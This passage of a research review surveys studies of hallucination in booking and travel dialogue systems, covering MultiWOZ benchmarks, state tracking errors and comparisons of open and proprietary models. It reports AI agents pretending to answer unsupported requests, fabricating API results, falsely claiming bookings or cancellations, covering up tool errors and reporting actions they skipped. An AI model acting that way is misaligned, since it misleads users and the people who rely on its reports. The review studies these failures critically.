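Each participant was supposed to hold five written conversations with GALAXY, a 2022 system with 109 million parameters that the researchers had trained on MultiWOZ 2.1. GALAXY was among the best systems on the MultiWOZ leaderboard but is tiny and old by current standards. One conversation was lost to a technical fault, leaving 50 with closed goals and 49 with open ones.

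One participant asked GALAXY whether Wagamama was pet-friendly. It replied, "Yes it is. Would you like to book it for you?" The participant asked for a table at seven that evening. Kim and colleagues use the term "pretending" for when a system acts as though it can meet a request or answer a question beyond its scope.

| Error | Closed goals, share of turns | Open goals, share of turns |
|---|---|---|
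| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Self-contradiction | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Poor fluency | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Pretending | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Other | 2.9% | 2.7% |

Only pretending increased tenfold. Open-goal conversations averaged 10.5 turns, so 23.6% corresponds to about 122 turns, compared with about 11 for closed goals. Some increase was inevitable because GALAXY had far more opportunities to pretend when users kept asking for things it couldn't provide. The paper doesn't report how often GALAXY pretended when it received an unsupported request, which would be more informative. The 49 open goals contained at most 98 such requests, fewer than the number of pretending turns. Participants had instructions to repeat a request up to twice if the system got it wrong, so GALAXY probably pretended more than once about some requests.

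The labels also depend heavily on the lead author, who labelled the whole collection after the researchers had developed the error categories together on ten conversations. A second annotator might have distinguished "pretending" from "irrelevant" differently. For example, when a participant asked for a hotel's cancellation policy and GALAXY replied that it would work on the booking, the lead author labelled the reply "irrelevant", although it also avoided a question the system couldn't answer. Still, a difference of 21 percentage points is unlikely to disappear under a different reading.

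An invented pet policy for Wagamama is an extrinsic hallucination under the 2022 definitions of Ji and colleagues, but it doesn't involve an unsupported entity, because the restaurant has a record in the database. Looking up the restaurant's name would not catch the error, and neither would the constraint solver, which has no variable for pets.

Participants finished only four of the 49 open-goal conversations without any inconvenience, compared with 24 of the 50 closed-goal ones, but none of their complaints concerned pretending. They couldn't see the database, and they had hoped to hear a confident "yes". They also had no more success in later conversations than in earlier ones, so five attempts weren't enough to teach them what the system could do.

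### GPT-4-turbo gives the opposite answer

Kim and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo some of the conversations in which GALAXY had made errors, using prompts adapted from InstructTODS. The model first chose an action from GALAXY's list, such as "inform", "request", "recommend" or "nooffer", and then wrote a reply based on the conversation and that action.

When asked about pets at Wagamama, GPT-4-turbo replied that the restaurant "does not allow pets inside" and offered to look for another. GALAXY had said that pets were allowed. One of them may well be right about the real restaurant, but neither model had any information about its pet policy. GPT-4-turbo's mistake is less likely to result in a diner with a dog being turned away, but it could cause them to miss a suitable restaurant.

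The model gave a much better reply about the cancellation policy, apologising and stating that it had no information. So it acknowledged that it lacked information in one conversation but not in another very similar one. With one published example for each type of error, the comparison can't show which response was typical.

Two of the other examples look worse than the paper suggests. In one, meant to show that GPT-4-turbo avoids needless repetition, the model writes that a table at Curry Prince is "all set". In the other, meant to show its fluency, it writes that it has cancelled a reservation. The prompts did not connect the model to a booking system, so both statements are false commitments of the kind that Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues asked their annotators to find. The paper presumably presents these replies as improvements because they read well.

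Kim and colleagues conclude that preventing a model from pretending depends on the design of the system as well as on the model, and their own test illustrates this. The prompt asked for a "natural and helpful" reply, provided no records to check, and offered no action that meant "the system can't determine this". The closest was "nooffer", which reports that no venue matches. These instructions left the model few ways to reply honestly, so the test is weak evidence of how GPT-4-turbo would behave with a database and an option to reply that it couldn't determine the answer. Two years later, *ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) still describes agents with access to tools as strong on fixed datasets but vulnerable to unexpected errors that users provoke.

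### Unavailable requests with newer models

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation on a larger scale, with GPT-4.1-mini playing the user. The simulated user had an ordinary MultiWOZ goal plus three requests that the booking system couldn't satisfy, such as a garden view, a pet-friendly guesthouse or a train with wheelchair access. The agent should decline these requests and still complete the ordinary bookings.

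They ran 89 MultiWOZ scenarios four times each with five models. A run succeeded only if the database ended up with the correct bookings and no others. They also counted how often an agent fabricated the result of an API call (a search or booking request to the database) instead of making the call.

| Model | Success, cooperative user | Success, unavailable requests | Fabricated results per dialogue, cooperative user | Fabricated results per dialogue, unavailable requests |
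|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 16.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Qwen3-235B, the larger of the two Qwen models, is the only model that fabricated a substantial number of search results. It produced around 400 in the 356 runs with unavailable requests, though these could be concentrated in a minority of conversations. Fabricating a search result is in one way worse than inventing a hotel in a reply, because the agent can then treat the fabricated result as data. Shim and colleagues attribute the model's 15-point drop in success to this.

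The cause may not be specific to unavailable requests. When the simulated user chatted about unrelated subjects, Qwen3-235B fabricated 1.01 results per dialogue, nearly as many as with unavailable requests, and its success rate fell further, to 57.3%. The model may lose track of what it has looked up whenever a conversation departs from the usual pattern. It fabricated far less on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks, with 0.05 results per dialogue for unavailable requests. The τ-bench prompt contained complete descriptions of the available functions, whereas the agent in the MultiWOZ version had to request them.

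When users asked for something unavailable, the GPT models and Llama-3.1-70B tended to repeatedly fetch function descriptions they already had. GPT-4.1-mini's repeated requests rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per dialogue, apparently because it was searching for a function that didn't exist. This failure wasted some of the 30 steps each agent had per conversation, but it is less misleading than making up an answer.

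These models may have made things up despite the zeros in the table. Suppose an agent books the correct guesthouse and adds, without checking, that dogs are welcome there. It has fabricated no API result, and the run counts as a success because the database contains the right booking. The reply is still the same kind of error as GALAXY's answer about Wagamama. Neither measure covers what the agents told users about the three impossible wishes, so someone would have to read those replies to catch such errors.

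Shim and colleagues also disabled an honest option that τ-bench normally gives agents, which is to hand a difficult customer over to a human. In an earlier trial with 240 runs for each type of user, GPT-4.1-mini used this option 17 times with cooperative users and 58 times with users who made unavailable requests. The researchers considered this excessive, and it would have made the agents' other behaviour hard to evaluate. For a company with staff available, though, a handover may be preferable to another attempt by the agent.

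Training can make agents more dependent on cooperative users. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ dialogues with such users. It then succeeded in 91.6% of new cooperative conversations but only 61.2% of those in which users requested something unavailable. They trained another copy on the same number of dialogues, 60% of them with difficult users, split equally among four types. This copy succeeded in 93.5% of cooperative conversations and 85.7% of those with unavailable requests. The improvement supports Kim and colleagues' argument that systems learn poor habits from overly convenient users, although the experiment measured completed bookings, not truthful replies.

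A missing function can also lead an agent to report an action it hasn't properly carried out. In one case from *TRACE* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, the researchers removed the tool that controls the fan. The user then asked for the front window defroster, and the assistant's rules required a higher fan speed when it was on. The baseline agent skipped that step and reported that the defroster was on. A version that had learned what the task required detected the missing tool and declined. This is a single illustrative case, and the driver could check the agent's report by watching whether the windscreen cleared.

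### Satisfied users and wrong answers

Users who accept an invented answer leave no complaint for a company to investigate. *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong* (Shourya, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set to check whether automatic evaluators can detect such conversations. The researchers wrote descriptions of 26 situations, and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 generated conversations to fit them, including the tool outputs. People and a language model then filtered the conversations, leaving 566.

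In one situation, "Hallucination Fallback", a tool returns nothing or doesn't respond, the agent makes up a plausible answer, and the user accepts it. This closely matches the empty results and timeouts in the fault-injection study. In another, "Hallucinated Edit", the tool's output shows an error and the agent covers it up. The test set measures only whether an evaluator notices these failures. It can't show how often agents behave this way, because the models that generated the examples were told to write the failures in.

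The next table shows results for conversations in which the user is satisfied but something has gone wrong. The errors also include others, such as choosing the wrong tool, so the figures aren't specific to invented answers.

| Evaluator | Faulty conversations caught when the user was satisfied |
|---|---|
| SPUR, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2% |
| SPUR, with GPT-4.1 | 0% |
| SCOPE, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 32% |
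| SCOPE, with GPT-4.1 | 42% |
| G-Eval, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37% |
| G-Eval, with GPT-4.1 | 42% |
| Skywork reward model | 70% |

SPUR missed nearly all of the faulty conversations, which is unsurprising because it estimates user satisfaction. SCOPE, the researchers' own method, extends SPUR with criteria for tool use and weights serious errors heavily enough to decide the score. It still missed most of the faulty conversations, and a later table in the paper lists 0% instead of 42% for the GPT-4.1 version, so the 42% figure is doubtful. G-Eval prompts a language model for an overall score from 1 to 5. The reward model, which scores text according to learned human preferences, caught the most faulty conversations but also rejected 18% of those that were fine.

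Unlike a hotel customer, these evaluators could see the tools' output in the conversations. A confident recommendation after an empty search result should be easy to spot, at least for a program that compares the two directly. That comparison fails for one of the scripted errors, in which the tool returns a success message without setting a reminder and the agent tells the user that the reminder is set. Shourya and colleagues point out that the transcript is then identical to that of a successful conversation, so an evaluator would need a separate record of the reminders that actually exist.

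## Invented slot values before the reply is written

In the fault-injection tests, researchers decided what the database returned. In a working system, the model can cause an empty result itself, because it also writes the query. Suppose a user asks for a cheap hotel in any area, and the database holds the same three hotels as before. The right answer is Alder House. If the step that records the dialogue state adds area = south, which the user never mentioned, the query returns nothing and the system reports that it has no cheap hotels. That reply matches the search result but is false. If the same step omits price = cheap, the query returns all three hotels, and the system may offer the expensive Bell Hotel.

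Invented values tend to cause a false "not found" because they narrow the search, while missed values widen it and tend to cause a wrong offer. A false "not found" can also lead to an invented venue, because an empty result is one of the situations in which the small open-weight models in the fault-injection study made things up.

### ChatGPT at four steps

Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, in *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, measured how often ChatGPT hallucinated at each step of a pipeline. They took 500 samples from MultiWOZ 2.1, 100 each for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. For every sample, ChatGPT produced a domain, a dialogue state, a list of actions and a reply. Three people labelled each output as hallucinated or not, and the majority decided. The paper doesn't specify the version of ChatGPT, but its newest citation is from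 2024, so the rates probably describe a model that is now long out of date.

| Step | Hallucinated outputs, out of 500 | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 30 | 6.0% | Chooses "attraction" when the user wants a taxi to a museum |
| Dialogue state | 85 | 17.0% | Records a museum's name as an area |
| Actions | 144 | 28.8% | Recommends a restaurant after a search that found none |
| Reply | 88 | 17.6% | Claims to have several guesthouses when the plan was to ask for an area |

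"Hallucination" is a broad label here. Picking the wrong one of five domains is a misclassification, and nothing in it is made up.

In the museum example, a state error could lead to a false "not found". The assistant suggests Kettle's Yard, and the user asks for its area, phone number and address. The correct state is type = museum, name = Kettle's Yard, area = west, but ChatGPT recorded type = museum, area = Kettle's Yard. A query for museums in an area called Kettle's Yard would return nothing, and the assistant might then report that it couldn't find the museum it had just suggested.

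Each step appears to have received correct input, so the rates cover only new errors, not inherited ones. If errors at the four steps were independent, about 46% of turns (0.94 × 0.83 × 0.712 × 0.824) would pass through the whole pipeline without an error. Errors probably cluster in difficult turns, which would raise that share. But a wrong state would cause further errors downstream, which can't be measured by testing each step separately.

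### A recommendation without a restaurant

In the most relevant example, from the action step, a user wants a moderately priced restaurant in the east. The assistant suggests Curry Prince, but the user would prefer Middle Eastern food. The dialogue state is correct (food = Middle Eastern, price = moderate, area = east), and the database returns "No suitable restaurant". The right actions are to report that no such restaurant exists and to ask about another cuisine. ChatGPT instead chooses "recommend" and "inform", both with food = Middle Eastern.

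The actions contain no restaurant name, so there is no unsupported entity yet, although Pan and colleagues describe this as a fabricated restaurant recommendation. The problem arises when the system turns the actions into a reply. In the paper's examples, the reply-writing step receives the conversation and the actions but not the database result, so it cannot detect that the search found nothing. Its instructions are to recommend somewhere that serves Middle Eastern food, and even a reply that follows them perfectly will mislead the user. The system can write something vague, such as "There are some Middle Eastern restaurants in the east," which is false, or it can supply a name, which will be unsupported.

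Pan and colleagues attribute the high rate at this step to its complex input, since the actions have to agree with the instructions, the conversation, the state and the database result. *ToolDial* (2025), which tests assistants that call outside tools, also found this step difficult. GPT models chose the right action only about 60% of the time, although they scored over 90% on a separate test of faithfulness. Not all of the wrong choices were hallucinations. One common mistake was to keep asking what the user wanted after the user had refused the suggested tool, when the model should have acknowledged failure and ended the conversation.

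### Training a detector on borrowed errors

Pan and colleagues also built a detector, THD (Task-oriented Hallucination Detector). Training it required many labelled errors, which are expensive to collect by hand, so they took correct outputs from other conversations and used them as wrong answers. To choose a suitable one, they gave each candidate a score:

hallucination score = relatedness to the input − similarity to the correct output

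Two language models turn the texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and measure how close they are. A good wrong answer should fit the subject of the conversation but differ from the right answer. Suppose a user wants a cheap hotel in the north and the correct reply offers Alder House. With made-up numbers, the scores might be:

| Candidate from another conversation | Relatedness | Similarity | Score |
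|---|---|---|---|
| "Alder House is in the north, and it's cheap" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "Carr Lodge is a moderate hotel in the north" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "Your train leaves at 9:15" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The method would choose Carr Lodge. It needs few resources and works for every step of the pipeline, but it is limited in catching invented venues. Every candidate comes from a real MultiWOZ conversation, so the venues in it are nearly always real. The detector is therefore trained on answers that don't fit the conversation, but rarely on invented names like Elm Court.

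THD is a small classifier based on DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019. The researchers trained it on all domains together, then added a small set of extra parameters for particular steps and domains. They tested it on 1,000 correct MultiWOZ samples paired with 1,000 borrowed errors, and then on the 500 real ChatGPT outputs. The table gives each detector's accuracy, the share of outputs it classified correctly. The last row follows from the hallucination rates above.

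| Detector and test | Domain | State | Actions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THD, borrowed errors | 93.98% | 94.42% | 81.85% | 85.18% |
| GPT-4, borrowed errors | 86.72% | 88.80% | 80.90% | 82.17% |
| ChatGPT, borrowed errors | 47.07% | 49.20% | 72.02% | 54.68% |
| Command R, borrowed errors | 41.75% | 37.17% | 68.25% | 66.83% |
| THD, real outputs | 95.93% | 82.67% | 70.13% | 81.40% |
| GPT-4, real outputs | 85.20% | 81.93% | 70.73% | 77.07% |
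| Flagging nothing, real outputs | 94.0% | 83.0% | 71.2% | 82.4% |

On borrowed errors, where guessing would score 50%, THD beat GPT-4 at every step, although GPT-4 did better on replies in M2M, a second dataset of film and restaurant conversations (86.88% to 78.13%). The results on real outputs were much less encouraging. Most of these outputs were fine, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 83% of the time on dialogue states. THD did better than such a program only for domains, and GPT-4 never did.

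Pan and colleagues conclude that training on borrowed errors carries over to real ones, but accuracy can't establish this. A detector that catches half the hallucinations and wrongly flags an equal number of correct outputs has the same accuracy as one that flags nothing, though it may be far more useful. The paper doesn't report how many hallucinations THD caught or how many correct outputs it flagged.

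### Joint goal accuracy

Most research on dialogue state tracking reports joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which the whole state is correct. A state counts as correct only if, as Lee and Pfister (2026), in *AVERT*, put it, there is "no missing or extra pair" of slot and value. An invented value and a missed one therefore count the same. In this example, two programs each make one mistake in the first turn:

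| User's message | Correct state | Tracker A | Tracker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need a cheap hotel." | price = cheap | price = cheap, area = south | (empty) |
| "It's for two people." | price = cheap, people = 2 | price = cheap, area = south, people = 2 | people = 2 |
| Joint goal accuracy | | 0 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 |

Tracker A will cause a false "not found", and Tracker B may cause a wrong offer. Both interpreted the second message correctly, but because the state accumulates, the early mistake makes that turn count as wrong too. A score of zero doesn't show which kind of error occurred or that there was only one.

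### Three ways to count inventions

One way to separate the two is to check whether the names in a predicted state occur in the conversation. *Know Thy Strengths* does this and reports the result as a "factuality" score. It tests two kinds of tracker from 2020 and 2021. Copying models mark where a name starts and ends in the conversation, so they can't produce a name that nobody has mentioned, while generating models write the state word by word and can produce anything. The paper also scrambles the letters of names in the test set, so that "Cambridge" becomes "mbadgceir", to test how the models handle unfamiliar names.

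| Type of tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Factuality, original names | Factuality, scrambled names | State correct with both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (two models) | 62.0–62.3% | 100% | 100% | 16.2–16.5% |
| Generating (three models) | 52.5–54.9% | 94.6–94.9% | 68.4–81.1% | 7.8–10.7% |

About one in twenty of the names that the generating models recorded was absent from the conversation when the names were familiar, compared with between one in five and one in three when they were scrambled. Some of the absent scrambled names were garbled copies, such as "osjkal" for a restaurant called "osdi jkal". A query for a garbled name finds nothing, so the restaurant seems to be missing even though it is in the database.

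The last column shows why a high factuality score isn't enough. The copying models never invented a name but were rarely right with both versions, often because they left the slot empty. The score also doesn't penalize a real name in the wrong slot. "Kettle's Yard" occurs in the conversation, so recording it as an area wouldn't count as an invention.

For *SpokenWOZ*, Si, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected 5,700 telephone conversations between people, based on the MultiWOZ database, and tested two OpenAI models that are now obsolete. When the researchers ignored every slot that should have been empty, joint goal accuracy rose from 13.75% to 30.81% for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and from 14.15% to 34.42% for text-davinci-003.

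In about 17% of turns, ChatGPT correctly recorded every value the user had given but made the state wrong by adding at least one the user hadn't. These were over half of the turns in which it recorded all the user's values correctly. In one example, the user says only that they are looking for a restaurant, and ChatGPT records food = international. Invented values appeared in more turns than this, because the 17% leaves out turns that also contained another error.

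Si and colleagues also measured the effect on offers. ChatGPT's Inform rate was 73.4% when it was given the correct state and its database results, but 23.4% when it used its own predicted state. The rate for SPACE, a smaller model trained for the task, fell only from 76.0% to 66.4%. Some of ChatGPT's drop could come from the scoring, if the scorer infers the offered venue from the dialogue state. But the researchers attribute the drop to the database returning venues that didn't meet the user's needs. They don't separate the effects of invented values from those of missed or misheard ones.

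Misheard names make it harder to say whether a value is invented. One caller asked for Lovell Lodge, which the speech recogniser transcribed as "lavelle lodge". Both OpenAI models copied the transcribed name. It matches the text they received, so it would pass a factuality check, but no hotel has that name and the search would fail.

Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, counted something different, namely invented slots. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT a description of the slots to track, without examples, and ran it on the 1,000 test conversations of MultiWOZ 2.1. Of all the slots it filled:

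- 90.4% were slots that the benchmark tracks.
- 8.6% were details that users can request, such as a hotel's address. The prompt encouraged these by telling ChatGPT to put a question mark for anything the user asked about.
- 0.3% were tracked slots under a different name.
- 0.6% were made up.

So only about 1% were troubling inventions. A program can easily discard an unknown slot, but an invented value in a real slot goes straight into the query.

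ChatGPT's joint goal accuracy was 31.5%, compared with about 60% for the best trained systems. It often recorded "dontcare" (no preference) for slots the user had never mentioned. When one user asked for a taxi from Pizza Hut after 04:30, ChatGPT's predicted state included hotel name = dontcare and attraction type = dontcare. Such values made up about 35% of the slots ChatGPT filled that should have been empty. An unwarranted "dontcare" lowers the score, but it is less harmful than an invented value such as area = south because it doesn't exclude any hotels.

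A much rarer error, found in 0.1% of the values taken from the conversation, could do more damage. When a user asked for a "high-end" Mexican restaurant, ChatGPT recorded price = high-end instead of the permitted value, "expensive". The recorded value matched the user's meaning, but a literal search for "high-end" would find nothing.

### Unsupported values in the answer key

The correct states in these tests come from human labels, and some of those contain unsupported values too. Zang and colleagues found values with no basis in the preceding conversation in 3,128 turns of MultiWOZ 2.1, spread over 948 dialogues, or about 9% of the dataset. They call these "hallucinated values", although people had entered them, and they describe four kinds:

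| Kind | What was said | What the label contains |
|---|---|---|
| Early markup | The user asks for moderately priced British food. | The name One Seven, a restaurant the clerk mentions only in the next message |
| Copied from the database | The user asks for the hospital's address. | Department = acute medical assessment unit, which nobody mentions |
| Typing error | The user wants a table at 5:00. | 15:00 |
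| Unstated time calculation | The user wants a taxi to arrive by the time of an 11:00 booking. | 10:45 |

These labels can mislead a model in training. If the name One Seven repeatedly appears in the state before anyone has said it, the model learns to sometimes supply a restaurant name by itself, which is very close to what researchers later criticise as hallucination. The time calculations have a milder effect, requiring the model to learn arithmetic that the labels apply inconsistently. For example, the labels round 12:08 to 12:15 in one dialogue but leave such times unchanged in others.

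The labels also distort scores. In the One Seven example, a tracker fails the turn if it records exactly what the user asked for, but passes if it guesses the restaurant's name. Zang and colleagues point out that inconsistent labels also penalise equivalent answers, such as "8:00" for "08:00". Trained systems can learn some of these labelling habits from the training data, but ChatGPT could not do so in the test by Heck and colleagues. Part of its deficit on MultiWOZ 2.1 may therefore reflect flaws in the labels.

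Zang and colleagues also compared the benchmark's list of permitted values with its database and found no exact match for 21.0% of them. The list included "free" as the name of an attraction and "no" as the name of a restaurant. Their corrected edition, MultiWOZ 2.2, changed labels in 17.3% of utterances. It also accepts several spellings of a value and uses "unknown" for requests that the database can't represent, such as a hotel for $100 a night. The constraint-solver study still found errors in MultiWOZ 2.3.

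### State tracking in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies count invented values separately, though mostly for small or older models. Pyun, Park and Jo (2025), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, divide errors into misses, where the prediction omits a correct slot-value pair, and hallucinations, where it includes a pair that isn't in the correct state. They also distinguish new errors from those carried over from earlier turns. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 8B and a compressed Llama 3 70B, and also ran an earlier method, RefPyDST, on Llama 3 8B.

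Hallucinations were generally more common than misses when the prompt contained no examples, but with ten examples, misses were more common for every system except GPT-3.5-turbo. A few examples evidently discourage models from filling slots nobody has mentioned. Models often invented values for the area slot, and the causes included misreading the user's questions and giving too much weight to the system's own descriptions. For instance, a model might record area = north because the assistant had mentioned a hotel there.

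Carried-over errors greatly outnumbered new ones in both settings, as the two-turn example would suggest. Spoken conversations have the same problem. *SpokenUS* (2026), a paper on a program that plays a caller, examined conversations in which performance had dropped sharply and found that wrong values from speech recognition usually stayed in the state to the end because nobody confirmed or corrected them.

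Lee and Pfister provide the clearest evidence that joint goal accuracy can hide an increase in invented values. Their system, AVERT, uses two 1-billion-parameter language models on SpokenWOZ. One transcribes the dialogue and drafts its state, and the other corrects the draft using only the text. AVERT then compares the values predicted in different turns and checks them against the recording. It can replace a value or add one that seems to be missing.

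| | Before AVERT | After AVERT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint goal accuracy | 38.34% | 40.13% | +1.79 points |
| Omitted values | 9,181 | 7,693 | −16.2% |
| Values inconsistent between turns | 7,109 | 5,916 | −16.8% |
| Hallucinated values | 5,834 | 6,197 | +6.2% |
| Other wrong values | 2,415 | 2,984 | +23.6% |

The system scored better on the usual measure but produced 363 more hallucinated values, which the caller had never given. Whether the higher score is worth the extra hallucinations depends on the service. If a missed preference leads to an unsuitable offer, the caller can reject it, but an invented preference can rule out a suitable hotel without the caller knowing.

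Many newer agents produce the database query directly from the conversation, without writing out a dialogue state. *Lost with a Map* examines eight such models on MultiWOZ and SGD. When a user changes a requirement, the old value still influences the model's choice alongside the new one. A query can therefore contain a value that the user mentioned but has since withdrawn, and a check for invented values would miss it.

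The models also left out conditions they had apparently encoded. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters made 687 omissions. In 197 of them, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that the slot was active and that the scores for its possible values didn't favour a wrong one. Another 222 had no clear cause. The researchers then added a program that uses these internal signals to correct the query. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, but task success rose only from 27.2% to 37.1%.

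## Open-weight and proprietary models compared

Many of the error rates so far come from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The most direct comparison in task-oriented dialogue suggests that proprietary models, which customers can use only through their owners' services, invent fewer entities such as hotels. However, it includes only one open-weight model, and a small one.

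### Filling the blanks in 950 dialogues

In a 2026 paper, Labruna and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with three proprietary OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and o1. They removed the slot values from 950 MultiWOZ dialogues and gave each model the resulting dialogues, each with its database. The model had to fill every blank using only the database and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The constraint solver then checked each completed dialogue.

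They report two scores. Global consistency accuracy (GCA) is the share of dialogues that satisfy every constraint. For variable consistency accuracy (VCA), the solver finds the valid solution closest to the model's answers and counts the values that match it:

GCA = fully consistent dialogues / all dialogues

VCA = values that match the closest solution / all values

Suppose a model fills all four blanks correctly in one dialogue and three of the six blanks in another. Its GCA is 1/2 and its VCA is 7/10.

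| Method | GCA | VCA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Most frequent value of the right type | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Random value of the right type | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Most frequent value of any type | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Random value of any type | 0.01 | 0.02 |

All three proprietary models did far better than Llama. Llama also did worse than a rule that ignores the conversation and fills each blank with the database's most common value of the right type, such as the most common area or price. Its VCA was even lower than that of random values of the right type. A model that can tell an area from a price should do better than that, so Llama may have had trouble with the format. The prompt required the original structure, spacing and punctuation, and a dropped line could have put later values in the wrong blanks.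 The paper doesn't separate format errors from wrong values.

The best models also score low, mostly for reasons other than invented venues. Dropping all three rules that compare the dialogue with database records raised the share of consistent dialogues only from about 0.14 to 0.23. The dialogues that still failed broke rules about using the right type of value or about which values must match or differ across the dialogue. Some dialogues may also have been impossible to complete. The paper counts valid solutions for 744 of the 950 dialogues, and if the other 206 have none, no model could have satisfied every constraint in more than about 78% of the full set.

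Filling blanks is an odd test of a booking assistant because many of the blanks are in the user's messages. Given "I'm looking for a restaurant serving ___ food", the model has to fill in the type of food the user wanted. A real assistant reads the request, searches, and can ask a question if something is unclear, but the model in this test can't ask questions or rewrite a sentence that doesn't fit the database.

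In the paper's example of an inconsistent result, the database lists two restaurants, both Italian, and the system's line reads, "There are no ___ restaurants in the area." The prompt allowed only values from the database, but any cuisine or price listed there would make the sentence false. The example also leaves the restaurant's name in the text, so the model has no chance to invent one.

The experiment therefore shows that Llama 3.1 8B was much worse than three OpenAI models at this task. Its size, its training or trouble with the format might explain the gap, but its age doesn't, since it is newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo. One model with 8 billion parameters can't show how open-weight models in general would do, especially since results vary widely among models of about that size. The fault-injection study gave six of them the same basic prompt and found rates from 17% to 59%.

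### Replies based on a supplied passage

The order becomes less clear when more open-weight models are compared. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 open-weight and four proprietary models on information-seeking conversations about subjects such as cities, music and animals. Each model received a passage of background knowledge and the conversation so far, and had to write one reply of up to 80 words without adding unsupported claims. The task did not involve searching a database or making bookings.

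HalluJudge, a version of Llama 2 7B that the researchers trained to detect hallucinations, checked the replies. The table gives some of the results for conversations in which the earlier replies were correct ones from the dataset.

| Model | Weights | Replies flagged | Dialogues with a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | proprietary | 2.77% | 11.70% |
| Mistral 7B | open | 3.14% | 12.91% |
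| GPT-3.5-Turbo | proprietary | 3.79% | 13.43% |
| DeepSeek 67B | open | 3.91% | 15.86% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | proprietary | 5.52% | 22.72% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | proprietary | 8.85% | 32.90% |
| Llama 2 70B | open | 9.81% | 34.35% |
| Baichuan2 13B | open | 13.20% | 45.95% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | open | 13.38% | 45.67% |

Six of the 17 open-weight models had a lower rate than the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and ten had a lower rate than the January 2024 version. Although Mistral 7B is about as small as the Llama model that did very badly at filling blanks, its rate was close to GPT-4o's.

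The judge is a serious weakness, however. On replies that models had written naturally, HalluJudge's verdicts matched the dataset's labels 79.4% of the time, but about 76% of those replies were labelled as free of hallucinations, so a program that flagged nothing would have done almost as well. Its accuracy and average recall imply that it detected only about 18% of the natural hallucinations. The rates in the table are therefore probably much too low. For the five models whose replies went into the dataset, HalluJudge flagged 6% of replies on average, whereas GPT-4 had labelled 24% of their replies as hallucinated.

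The order of the models could still be right if HalluJudge missed about the same share for each, but its training data gives a reason to doubt this. Every GPT-4 reply in that data was one the researchers had asked the model to make false, while the correct replies came from an earlier dataset or from other models. HalluJudge may therefore have learned to treat GPT-4's style as a sign of hallucination, which would raise the measured rates of the two older GPT-4 versions. GPT-4o's low rate suggests that any such bias didn't extend to every later model.

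Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, came to a more conventional conclusion. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 12 open-weight models on nine tasks and called the two proprietary models "clear winners". Their results by task are more useful than the overall ranking:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent software packages | 6% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
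| Unsupported facts in summaries | 2% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Unsupported facts in simplified text | 6% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Unsupported facts in biographies | 17% | 13% | 35% | 33% | 52% |
| Nonexistent scientific references | 62% | 33% | 56% | 59% | 78% |
| Impossible lists attempted | 38% | 39% | 55% | 81% | 33% |

The best open-weight models were about level with the proprietary ones on summaries, where the prompt contained the source text. GPT-3.5 did the checking, including of its own summaries, and agreed with people on only 91% of a sample, so the differences are too small to measure reliably. The gap was much larger for biographies, where models had to rely on what they had learned in training. A restaurant assistant that keeps to the records in its prompt is more like the summary task, but if it starts recommending places from memory, it is closer to the biography task.

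The last row of the table comes closest to a request for a hotel that doesn't exist. Its prompts asked for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v", and invited the model to answer "no response" if it couldn't comply. Mistral 7B attempted an answer least often of the 14 models, slightly less often than either of the two proprietary models.

### Travel questions with the records in the prompt

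Both of those studies used models from 2024 or earlier. BOULDER, a 2026 benchmark by Kartáč and colleagues, covers newer models and more closely resembles a booking service. It compares six open-weight models (Qwen3 4B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen3 30B, Command A 111B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2) with two proprietary ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

The benchmark has 800 questions, 100 for each of eight tasks, such as adding up ticket prices or finding the last train that arrives before sunset. Each question comes in two forms. In one, the model gets only the question and the records. In the other, it gets the same records as search results in a conversation and has to answer as a travel assistant.

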